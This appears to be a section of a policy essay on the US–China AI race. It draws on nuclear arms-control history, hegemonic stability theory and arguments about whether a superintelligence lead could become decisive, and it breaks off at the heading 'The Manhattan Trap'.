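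American chip controls slowed Chinese AI, but they also gave Beijing a stronger reason to build the industry that would let it race. Although China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, Chan thinks the controls in 2022 and 2023, along with earlier ones on Huawei, made self-sufficiency a priority for the whole state. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese-made chips had nearly 41 per cent. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

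Talk of victory also weakens the people in China who might argue for restraint. In the first line of its July 2025 AI plan, the White House announced a race for global dominance. At a conference in Shanghai at the time, Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, heard a Chinese participant say that the plan made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, recommend that the United States assure Beijing that it does not mean to use AI to undermine the Party's rule. Without that assurance, they warn, China might build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. Chen's essay suggests that they are right about what Beijing fears, but the assurance would be hard to believe. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei described a strategy in which democracies would use superior AI to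 make authoritarian countries choose between becoming democratic and sharing the benefits, or facing a stronger military. Amodei doesn't speak for the government, but a Chinese official could hardly ignore such a plan from the head of a leading American laboratory.

### Who gives up more

Both governments gain from avoiding a disaster, but Brundage and Werner think the two governments' interests conflict over *relative gains*, meaning how much each side gets compared with the other. A limit on AI is bound to raise this problem, because any formula for it favors one side.

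Suppose the United States has ten units of compute for training its best models and China has two. If each gives up half, the United States keeps its five-to-one advantage and China gives up its chance to catch up. If both accept a ceiling of two, the United States loses its whole lead and China loses nothing. Negotiators could trade concessions on different issues, perhaps by giving China access to chips for civilian uses in return for a lower ceiling on training. Such a trade is harder while Washington keeps chip controls out of the talks.

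### Companies, legislators and voters

American companies have put a lot of money into keeping regulation light. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, Leading the Future, in August 2025. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that might "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two funds of its own. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of a race a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

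The industry is divided, however. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and calls export controls "misguided", while Anthropic has lobbied for tighter ones. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk backed the call, but it commits nobody to a date or a limit. Its slogan is "pace the frontier", which Thorbecke calls "incredibly hollow". But if the same companies lobbied for an agreement, they would remove one of the main obstacles to it.

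Politicians who deal with China risk being attacked for it at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. At about that time, Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. A few months later, Bessent himself proposed the incident channel to China. Brundage and Werner had predicted something like this, arguing that Trump's taste for deals and lack of interest in spreading liberal values might make a narrow bargain with Beijing easier.

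A binding treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, so a minority can block one. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can cancel it. Xi Jinping faces no such vote and no election. Resistance in China is more likely to come from security officials and from the firms and local governments that are counting on AI for growth.

Public opinion in the United States leaves some room for restraint. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Gallup did not ask whether respondents would still want this if China kept going. Opinion in China is much more favourable to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.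 Ipsos surveyed people online, so its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Both polls predate the alarms of 2026. Within these limits, they suggest that an American government could present a slowdown as protection, while a Chinese government would have to justify restricting a popular technology.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union faced these problems in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose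 of its existing ones and hand over its atomic knowledge.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would work out controls afterwards, and the veto would stay.

Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. If the American plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs, and inspectors would have mapped the Soviet Union's uranium and factories. A similar collapse of the Soviet plan would have left the United States with no bombs and no way to know whether Moscow was building any. Even if the American plan had fully succeeded, the two sides would have been unequal, because American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb while the international authority stopped Soviet scientists from learning. Moscow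 also expected the United States and its friends to hold a majority on the authority. On 1 July, soon after the talks began, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect because the Soviet Union opposed it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

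A better order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies had already supplied much of the design. He may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans offered. The dispute over the order of steps explains why neither government could accept the other's proposal, but it does not show that both would have accepted a different one.

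The United States and China would face a similar dispute over AI. Washington would want China to declare its chips and admit inspectors before American laboratories slowed down, and Beijing would want the slowdown, or an end to chip controls, first. Governments can reduce this problem by taking small steps in turn. If each gives up something worth 100 in ten stages, whoever goes first risks 10 at a time instead of 100. They can open data centres to inspectors a few at a time, but this approach suits secrets less well, since nobody can take back an algorithm after the other side has seen it. Negotiators today would at least start from a smaller gap than Baruch and Gromyko did. In April 2026, Chan put the American lead in models at several months or more, and China already knows how to build advanced AI.

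### What made later agreements possible

The superpowers and other states did sign important agreements from 1963. The table compares them with the Baruch Plan and a possible limit on AI development.

| Agreement | Visible objects | Balance of power | Recent fright | Parties that mattered most | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | Mines and plants, but only with access | American monopoly | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 2 | Hopes for atomic power |
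| Test ban, 1963 | Explosions and fallout, detectable from abroad | American lead, but each could destroy the other's cities | Cuban missile crisis | 3 | Very low |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Reactors and fuel, with inspectors | Unequal by design | China's first test in 1964 | 2, then many | High |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | Silos, submarines and radars, seen from space | Rough parity | None | 2 | Very low |
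| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Almost none | Little thought to depend on it | None | A few | High |
| Limit on AI development | Large data centres, but not algorithms or small sites | American lead | Incidents, but no catastrophe | 2, plus several companies | Extremely high |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had hoped to ban underground tests too, but the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for banning the tests they could detect from outside. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened President Kennedy and Premier Khrushchev the previous October, and parents were worried about fallout in milk. Kennedy won over his generals by promising an energetic programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved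 the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Both superpowers kept testing underground for decades.

Governments could copy this bargain by banning only the largest training runs. Such a ban would be easy to check and would face less resistance at home, but developers would continue their work by other means. AI has also caused no scare comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, and waiting for one is dangerous if the first real disaster could leave no chance to recover.

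SALT I, the 1972 agreement on strategic arms, froze the number of missile launchers for five years, while the ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles. By then the Soviet Union had caught up, so a freeze would no longer leave it behind. Satellites could count silos, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Relative gains were still a problem, because the freeze allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. American negotiators accepted this because their side had more bombers and more warheads on each missile, but Congress asked that future treaties not leave the United States with lower levels. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries put more of them on each missile. Limits on compute have the same weakness, since developers can get more out of each chip. They are also harder to check because, unlike a missile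 silo, the hardware needed for a given amount of compute gets smaller every year. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it.

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the superpowers kept their own weapons and agreed to keep the bomb from everyone else. In return, they offered other countries civilian nuclear technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The United States and China share a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and their talks have made the most progress on this issue. But anyone can copy a model, whereas bomb material is scarce and hard to make. Restricting access to models would also require China to give up a successful commercial strategy, because its companies have won users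 around the world by publishing the weights of many of their best models. Other countries would expect something in return, as they did in 1968.

The United States could easily sign the Biological Weapons Convention because President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly on advice that the weapons were of little military use. The Soviet Union also joined, then expanded its own programme through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

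In the ways that matter most for cheating, AI looks more like biology than like missiles. The same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, and the same data centre can train medical or military models. Much of the work also takes place in private companies, which *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) lists as a difficulty alongside AI's opacity and intangible nature. Large data centres are the main exception, and an agreement limited to them would have more in common with SALT. That is a good reason to reach one while the most capable models still need them.

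### Whether cooperation on safety spreads dangerous knowledge

One objection to working with China, which applies even if China does not cheat, is that an American who helps a Chinese laboratory make its models safer may also help make them more powerful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Developers train models on human ratings to make them behave, but the same method can teach a model Communist Party ideology. Tests of hacking ability can also be used as training material. *Interpretability* research, which studies how a model works inside, has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would especially help developers who are short of chips. Safer AI is also easier to put into weapons. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of this on their own eventually, but RAND argues that getting it even a few months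 sooner could matter if progress speeds up.

The United States shared the technology for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. According to RAND, years of earlier contact between experts had made this easier. The United States did not share the technology with Pakistan, partly because officials feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

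For AI, RAND suggests starting with subjects that reveal little about how to build a model: how to manage risk, which abilities should count as red lines, and how to report incidents. Americans might also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of its regulations on AI systems at the time required in some form. This answers the objection well for the exchanges the two governments have planned so far. It helps less with loss of control, because a laboratory that doesn't know how to align a superintelligence needs technical knowledge. Rendall and colleagues therefore favour joint safety research, which would make whoever deploys a superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it.

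The balance therefore depends on the method. A technique that prevents a model from deceiving its developers, and does little to make it more capable, is worth giving to a rival for the same reason as the nuclear locks, but a detailed hacking test is not. Experts from both countries would have to tell the two kinds of method apart, and Xiao reports that they have fewer and fewer chances to meet. Some worry that joining honest technical discussions could make later travel harder, so Xiao proposes meetings online or in third countries.

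## What a hegemon is and how it can supply order

Rival states struggle to cooperate partly because no authority above them can enforce a deal or pay for things they all need. A powerful enough state might do both. Political scientists and economists have studied this possibility since the 1970s, mainly in trade and finance, where two countries have come close to doing this.

### Hegemons, empires and governments

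A *hegemon* is a state strong enough to set and enforce the main rules for other states, which still govern themselves. An *empire* goes further and takes over the government of other peoples. A *world government* would have legal authority over every state and the means to enforce it. *Unipolarity* is a distribution of power in which one state has no peer, whether or not it sets rules for the rest. *Singleton* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a state, a world government, an alliance or an AI.

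Some writers on AI use "hegemon" to mean something much stronger. A forum post, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, defines an AI hegemon as an entity, possibly a company, whose superintelligence gives it so much power that no coalition of rivals can effectively constrain it. Neither Britain nor the United States, the usual historical examples of hegemons, ever had that much power.

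Britain in the nineteenth century was several of these things at once. It governed India as an empire and forced it to trade with the world. In Europe it led through treaties, example and the attraction of its large market. But it could neither tempt nor compel the United States to give up its high tariffs, as Krasner (1976) notes in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*. In 1880 Britain's share of world trade was 2.2 times that of France, its nearest competitor, yet the British economy was only about four-fifths the size of America's. Britain was therefore at most a hegemon in trade and finance, and the world was not unipolar. By the early 1980s some scholars doubted that Britain had been a hegemon even in those areas, according to Keohane (1982) in *The demand for international regimes*.

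The United States in 2000 is a clearer case of unipolarity. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and the American economy had just gone through its longest peacetime expansion, as Cohen (2008) recalls in *A Really Big Question*. The United States was also a hegemon over its allies and much of the world economy. It was not a singleton, because other states could act against its wishes on important matters. In 1998, for example, 120 countries voted to create the International Criminal Court although the United States voted against it.

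Like a world government, the UN Security Council can issue orders that legally bind every UN member. But it cannot govern the strongest states, because each of its five permanent members can veto a decision and the Council depends on member states for troops. If the five always acted together, they would come much closer to being a singleton.

A treaty body with its own enforcement powers is harder to classify. Suppose states set up an agency that could inspect any data centre and switch off chips used to break its rules. It would not be a hegemon, since it would not be a state. If the United States or China could leave on six months' notice, the agency would have only the power those states allowed it. If no state could leave, it would be a world government for one subject, and its influence would spread to others as economies came to depend on AI. The atomic authority proposed in the Baruch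 Plan of 1946 would have been closer to this, since no country could have vetoed a punishment.

### What "stable" can mean

A stable hegemon might be one that no rival can overturn, one that does not collapse from within, or one whose policy does not change. A state can have one of these properties without the others. Napoleon's France fell to a coalition of rivals. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a military defeat by its main rival. The United States was in no danger of either fate in August 1971, when it stopped exchanging dollars for gold and undid the monetary rules it had largely written. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) points out that it did this unilaterally.

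Policy on AI can change just as suddenly. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The revocation left American power much the same. For a dominant state to keep AI safe for decades, its safety policy has to last as well as its power. But a policy that nobody can change is also dangerous if it turns out to be bad.

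Gilpin (1987), in *The Political Economy of International Relations*, argues that hegemony tends to undermine itself. The leading state spends more on consumption and defence and less on investment. Its trade and foreign investment spread its technology to other countries, some of which become competitors. Its citizens also tire of paying for an order from which others seem to gain more. Gilpin notes that the time this takes varies widely. Venice arguably dominated the economy of the western Mediterranean for a thousand years and Britain led for over a century, whereas Gilpin thought American hegemony was in decline after only three decades.

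A leader in AI would face a version of this problem. If it shared its best models to win followers, it would help some of them catch up, and if it kept the models to itself, they would have less reason to follow.

### Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner

*Hegemonic stability theory* holds that an open and stable world economy needs a dominant state to support it. "Stability" refers to the economic order, not to the dominant state's position. The economist Charles Kindleberger set out the idea in *The World in Depression*, his 1973 history of the 1930s. Kindleberger had helped prepare the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War, and Cohen describes the theory as "simply the Marshall Plan writ large".

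In the 1920s international payments ran in a circle. Americans lent money to Germany, which used it to pay war reparations to France and Britain. France and Britain then repaid their war debts to the United States. The circle broke when American lending shrank at the end of the decade. In 1930 the United States raised its tariffs sharply, and other countries followed. Britain had lent to other countries in earlier financial crises but was now too weak to do so, and it left the gold standard in September 1931. In 1933 President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold shortly before a conference in London that was meant to restore order.

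Kindleberger concluded that the Great Depression was so deep and long because Britain was unable to stabilise the international economic system and the United States was unwilling to. A leader would have kept its market open to foreign goods, continued to lend abroad during the slump and supplied emergency cash in a panic. All of this is expensive, and Kindleberger expected the leader to pay more than its share.

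Gilpin adds that a hegemon must want an open economy as well as be strong. The other major powers must also see some benefit in one, because the hegemon can encourage them to follow the rules but cannot compel them. They must also regard its leadership as legitimate. A dominant state that is not committed to open markets is more likely to build something like the Soviet bloc.

Krasner explains why a hegemon might want open trade for selfish reasons. A large, advanced economy depends less on trade than a small one does, and its workers can move more easily into other jobs. It therefore loses less if trade stops, so it can get its way by threatening to close its market. Open trade raises both its income and its political power.

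### Who pays for a public good

Kindleberger treated economic stability as a *public good*, something people can enjoy without paying for it and that one person can use without leaving less for others. The same reasoning applies to some AI safety measures. Suppose it costs 100 to do research that shows every developer how to stop a model from deceiving its users, and the research brings benefits worth 200 in total.

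| Who benefits | Benefit to each of these states | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| One state gets 60% | 120 | It pays 100 alone and gains 20 |
| Two states get 30% each | 60 | Neither pays alone, but each gains 10 if they split the cost |
| Ten states get 10% each | 20 | None pays alone, though each would gain 10 if all ten split the cost |

In the first row, the other states share benefits worth 80 and pay nothing. The large state may resent this, but it does better by paying than by going without the measure. With ten equal states, each would like the others to pay, and the measure may never be taken even though it is worth twice its cost. A state pays alone only if its share of the benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit, which here is 50 per cent.

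Higher stakes make a hegemon less necessary. If the measure prevented a catastrophe and was worth 2,000 in total, each of ten equal states would gain 200, and any of them would rather pay the whole cost of 100 than go without. They might still lose time waiting for another state to pay.

A moratorium is different because no state can supply it alone. If ten countries can build a dangerous AI, all ten have to hold back, and a hegemon would have to persuade, pay or force each of the other nine. In the example, a state that gains 120 from success could afford to pay three reluctant countries 30 each, but not nine. Each country that could wreck the agreement would also have a reason to demand a larger payment.

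### Small groups and institutions

The political scientist Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1985 that a small group can take the leader's place. In the second row of the table, two states get 60 each, and each agrees to contribute 50 only if the other does too. Neither gains by backing out, because it would save 50 and lose 60. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a set of states a "k-group". Snidal therefore regarded the single hegemon as a special case of a more general collective action problem.

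The same arithmetic suggests that a leader's decline need not be bad. If its share of the benefit falls from 60 to 30 per cent while a partner's share rises to 30, the two can still provide the measure and divide the cost more evenly. But if each expects the other not to pay, neither will. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agree with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but they criticise his argument and offer a different model to support the same conclusion.

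When partners are more equal, the task gets harder as their number grows. Among the ten equal states, at least six would have to share the cost for each of them to gain, and each would rather be one of the four that pay nothing. The United States and China are few enough to form a k-group on AI, but each also worries about what the other will do with the benefits.

Robert Keohane replies in *After Hegemony* that institutions can help states keep cooperating after a dominant power declines, though he accepts that the United States oversaw the creation of the main economic institutions after 1945. Institutions make it easier to negotiate, because states don't have to start afresh for each problem. They also provide information about who is keeping the rules, so a state that cheats on one issue may lose other states' trust on the next.

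Keeping an institution going is also easier than creating one. Gilpin, who expected much more trouble from American decline, agrees and quotes Kindleberger's example of the World Health Organization, which took eighty years to establish although every country gains from controlling disease. This makes Keohane's argument less reassuring for AI. The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel and to hold talks, but they have no established body like the International Monetary Fund to inherit, so someone would first have to do the harder work of building one.

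### Providing order and charging for it

A hegemon can supply order as a service, or it can use its position to make others contribute. Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (1987) compares these approaches to a carrot and a stick. With the carrot, the leader rewards smaller states for taking part. With the stick, it threatens states that leave, and it may keep most or all of the gains.

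Charging can be fair. In the first row of the table, the smaller states together receive benefits worth 80. If the hegemon made them pay 40 of the cost of 100, they would bear 40 per cent of the cost for 40 per cent of the benefit. If it charged them 70, they would still gain 10, but the hegemon would take 90 of the total net benefit of 100. If it charged them 120, they would be worse off than with no safety measure at all, and only force or fear would keep them in. An AI hegemon might also demand other things in return for access to its models, such as military bases or votes at the United Nations.

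The two historical hegemons, Britain and the United States, supplied order and took something in return. The United States lent money and opened its market after 1945, but it also profited from issuing the currency other countries wanted to hold. Britain offered European farmers a growing market for their grain, while its forces intervened often in Latin America and opened much of Africa to trade. What a country received from a hegemon therefore depended a good deal on whether it could refuse.

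The Soviet threat gave the United States a reason to be generous. Washington let Western Europe and Japan restrict American goods to keep them on its side, and its military protection gave them a strong reason to accept the arrangement. Webb and Krasner complain that later writers on hegemony paid too little attention to this rivalry. A country that dominated AI without a serious rival would have less need to keep its followers happy.

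### What the historical tests found

Krasner tested the theory on trade from 1820 to the 1970s. He counted a period as open when tariffs fell, trade grew relative to national income and countries traded less within regional blocs. These measures did not always move together, so the table simplifies a little.

| Period | Leading economy | Trade | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opened | Yes |
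| 1880–1900 | Britain, starting to decline | Closed modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Opened | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States, strongest but reluctant to lead | Closed | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opened | Yes |
| 1960–1970s | United States, declining | No clear turn to closure | No |

Three out of six is a weak result. Krasner explains the failures by arguing that Britain and the United States were slow to change policies that no longer suited them, because those policies had strengthened groups at home that wanted to keep them. The interwar failure may also have a simpler cause, which is that the United States was not strong enough to lead even if it had wanted to. Its share of world trade in the late 1920s was only 26 per cent larger than the next country's, while Britain's in 1880 had been more than twice the next country's.

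When Webb and Krasner returned to the question in 1989, the world economy was still open, although many scholars had expected for more than a decade that American decline would close it. Between 1980 and 1987 world trade grew by 2.9 per cent a year and output by 2.1 per cent. This counts against the theory only if the United States had stopped being a hegemon. Its share of the output of the rich industrial democracies had fallen from 58 per cent in 1953 to 40 per cent in 1970, but was still about 40 per cent in 1986. Keohane later conceded that the title *After Hegemony* had been premature. If so, the open trade of those years is not good evidence for Keohane's view either, because the institutions had not yet operated without a leader.

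Later research gave Krasner more support. *Regional Power and Trade* (2015) reports that other scholars, using different definitions of hegemony, found the same link between concentrated power and trade. But under any of these definitions, the modern period has only two hegemons, and both had their own reasons to favour open trade.

Eichengreen looked at money instead of trade and found that a dominant economy helped in some periods but was never enough on its own. The gold standard before 1914 and the dollar system after 1945 both also depended on cooperation between governments. Leading the system also made leadership harder to sustain. Other countries needed more dollars as their economies grew, but the supply of gold grew slowly, so the United States found it harder to keep its promise to exchange dollars for gold.

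Eichengreen's theoretical model casts doubt on the hegemon as an enforcer. Suppose that a country gains 3 at another's expense by devaluing its currency, and that each devaluation causes disruption that costs the two countries 10 in total, shared in proportion to their size. If they are the same size, a country that devalues loses 5 to gain 3, so neither devalues. If one country makes up only a fifth of their combined size, it loses 2 to gain 3, so it devalues. The larger country could win back the 3 by devaluing too, but it would lose 8 from the new disruption, so it does not retaliate.

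This result depends on the hegemon having no way to punish that would hurt it less. A state that controlled the supply of advanced chips could, with little harm to itself, cut off a small country that broke a safety rule. It would be much harder to punish a large customer this way, or a country that made its own chips.

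## Whether one state could win a decisive lead, and the dangers of trying

Britain and the United States led other countries, but neither could dictate to every great power. Some people who want the United States to race for superintelligence expect superintelligence to give it the power to do that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, one large enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". A state with this advantage could impose its rules on Russia and China even if they saw no benefit in following them.

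A state can be well ahead in AI without having a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of military dominance. At the lower level, a state can subdue its rivals by conventional means but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. At the higher level, a "strategic monopoly", it no longer has to fear those weapons, and only this level is a decisive strategic advantage.

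### Four separate claims

People who favour racing often argue as if a single claim were at stake. Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, finds four:

1. It is possible to build AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first to have one.
3. The United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the huge investment.
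4. Trying to build it is the best way to make American values prevail, even after rivals react.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. AI that could dominate the world might be possible, but it might be bad even for Americans if the United States had it, because a president could use it against them. Having such AI might be good for the United States, but building it might take forty years. And even if the United States could build it in five years, it might be better off not trying, because China might attack the project, or both countries might cut corners on safety and lose control of their AI.

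The fourth claim compares racing with other policies, so it can be false even if the United States beats China. The winner of an arms race can end up stronger than its rival but worse off than if nobody had raced.

Despite doubts about the third claim, supporters of racing can fairly argue that if Chinese control of such AI would be a catastrophe, even a modest chance that it is within reach could justify the expense, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But unlike buying insurance, an American race might increase the danger it is meant to protect against, by making China more likely to race.

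### Aschenbrenner's argument for racing

The best-known case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He thinks China is still in contention and, if it won, could use the technology to make totalitarian rule permanent. He concludes that the United States should build superintelligence first, with a healthy lead that would leave it time for safety work and let it set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dario Amodei proposes a similar strategy for a coalition of democracies.

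*Against racing to AGI* identifies four assumptions behind arguments of this kind: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not would bring a decisive advantage; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other country is already racing or is likely to start. The last assumption is weak for China today, since its government has not organised a national effort to reach AGI first. Aschenbrenner could answer that a later Chinese effort would be just as dangerous, but a later effort makes the need to race now less urgent.

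The end of the plan is also unclear. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war while the United States was building superintelligence. Afterwards, the United States would have to intimidate China into accepting an American safety regime, or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Whether it could do either would depend on the size of its lead.

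### How a small lead could grow

American laboratories are only months ahead of Chinese ones. The argument that such a lead could become decisive relies on AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a laboratory with an AI that matches the best human researchers and works 100 times as fast. The laboratory makes 10,000 copies, which design a better AI, and that AI then designs the next. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the laboratory would fit a decade of development into a year.

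Suppose the United States is six months ahead when its AI starts to speed up research tenfold. In the six months before China reaches the same point, American laboratories make as much progress as they would have made in five years at the old pace. China then speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. The capability gap is now equal to those five years of progress, but China still reaches every milestone six months after the United States. In this example the lead becomes decisive only if the United States uses those six months to disarm China or stop its programme.

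Research could also keep accelerating, which would widen the gap. Whether it does depends on how much harder each advance is than the last. Suppose every new generation of AI doubles the speed of research and the first takes 12 months.

| Research needed for each new generation | Months taken by the first four generations |
|---|---|
| The same as for the last one | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
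| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

The first row is an *intelligence explosion*, in which any number of generations would fit into two years. In the third row, progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the work. Chip shortages or the time experiments take could slow it further.

### Evidence from 2026

Some recent evidence suggests that AI progress is accelerating. Developers try to lower a base model's *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of this loss on its own code. METR calculated from the data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The calculation does not show how much of the speedup came from AI doing research, since new human ideas and better data could also lower the loss.

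Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI has helped its progress. In October, according to the news site Decrypt, it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in the interview of 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

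Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI may be doing a lot of useful work just to keep progress steady, as in the second row of the table. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting the company's products.

Broader measures of capability are also mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time developers introduced "reasoning" models, but one of its four metrics shows no acceleration. That metric comes from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power to run models around the same time, so automated research may not have caused the acceleration.

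The first row of the table is therefore a serious possibility, at least for a while, but nobody has shown that it describes AI research. Even if research in American laboratories clearly accelerated, that would not show that the United States was widening its lead, because Chinese laboratories can also use AI in their research.

### Why a lead might not be decisive

Nuclear weapons are the most important obstacle. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon points out that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting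 a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape this, a state with superintelligence would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of them. Suppose the rival has 100 weapons and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, it rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves about a one in ten chance of losing a city. An attack on the rival's command network might disable many weapons together, so the failures would not be independent, but Fearon expects such damage to be temporary.

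Near-perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a state can deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate government might even smuggle bombs into its rival's territory in advance.

Fearon's argument applies only to countries with nuclear weapons. A state that led in AI could still coerce most of the world's governments, and would then be a much stronger hegemon than Britain or the United States ever was. The argument also depends on rivals having time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues list possible breakthroughs that would threaten a nuclear deterrent, including a way to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. If several of these arrived within months, a rival might not be able to build new defences fast enough.

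Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence partly because people cannot yet conceive of what it would do. Something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, so this is a good reason not to rely completely on Fearon's conclusion, but it does not support a confident forecast of dominance. Fearon's case rests on specific obstacles, and anyone who expects superintelligence to overcome them all should explain how or acknowledge that they are guessing.

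#### Catching up by theft or imitation

*Against racing to AGI* argues that there may be no single decisive level of capability. If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country racing for a decisive lead would therefore have to stay far ahead of its rivals, who could prevent that by stealing its models. Specialists generally rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can stop the best-resourced states. Moving up to four or five would probably take much longer than a few months. Rivals could also train their own models on a leading model's answers.

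In the six-month example, if China stole the model in the third month, it would erase most of the new lead, provided it had enough chips to run the model and the skill to improve it. The lead therefore depends on security and access to chips as well as research. AI might eventually make networks much easier to defend, which would make theft a weaker check on a lead.

It also takes time for factories to produce newly designed weapons in large numbers and for armed forces to learn to use them. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, cited in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a state could quickly turn an advance in AI into military dominance, because military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons. Advanced robots could shorten these delays, but robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

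#### Strength and control

A stronger state cannot always make others obey. Mateusz notes that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose the governments it wanted. But American leaders fought these as limited wars, using only part of their country's strength, because the outcome mattered less to them than to their opponents. A government that saw its survival at stake would make greater sacrifices. AI could also supply some of the soldiers, police and administrators that an occupation needs.

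How much power a state racing for AI dominance would need depends on its goal. Governing a hostile China would take far more power than preventing it from building superintelligence. But even prevention requires a way to stop a nuclear power from doing something it considers vital, for as long as the ban lasts.

### The Manhattan Trap

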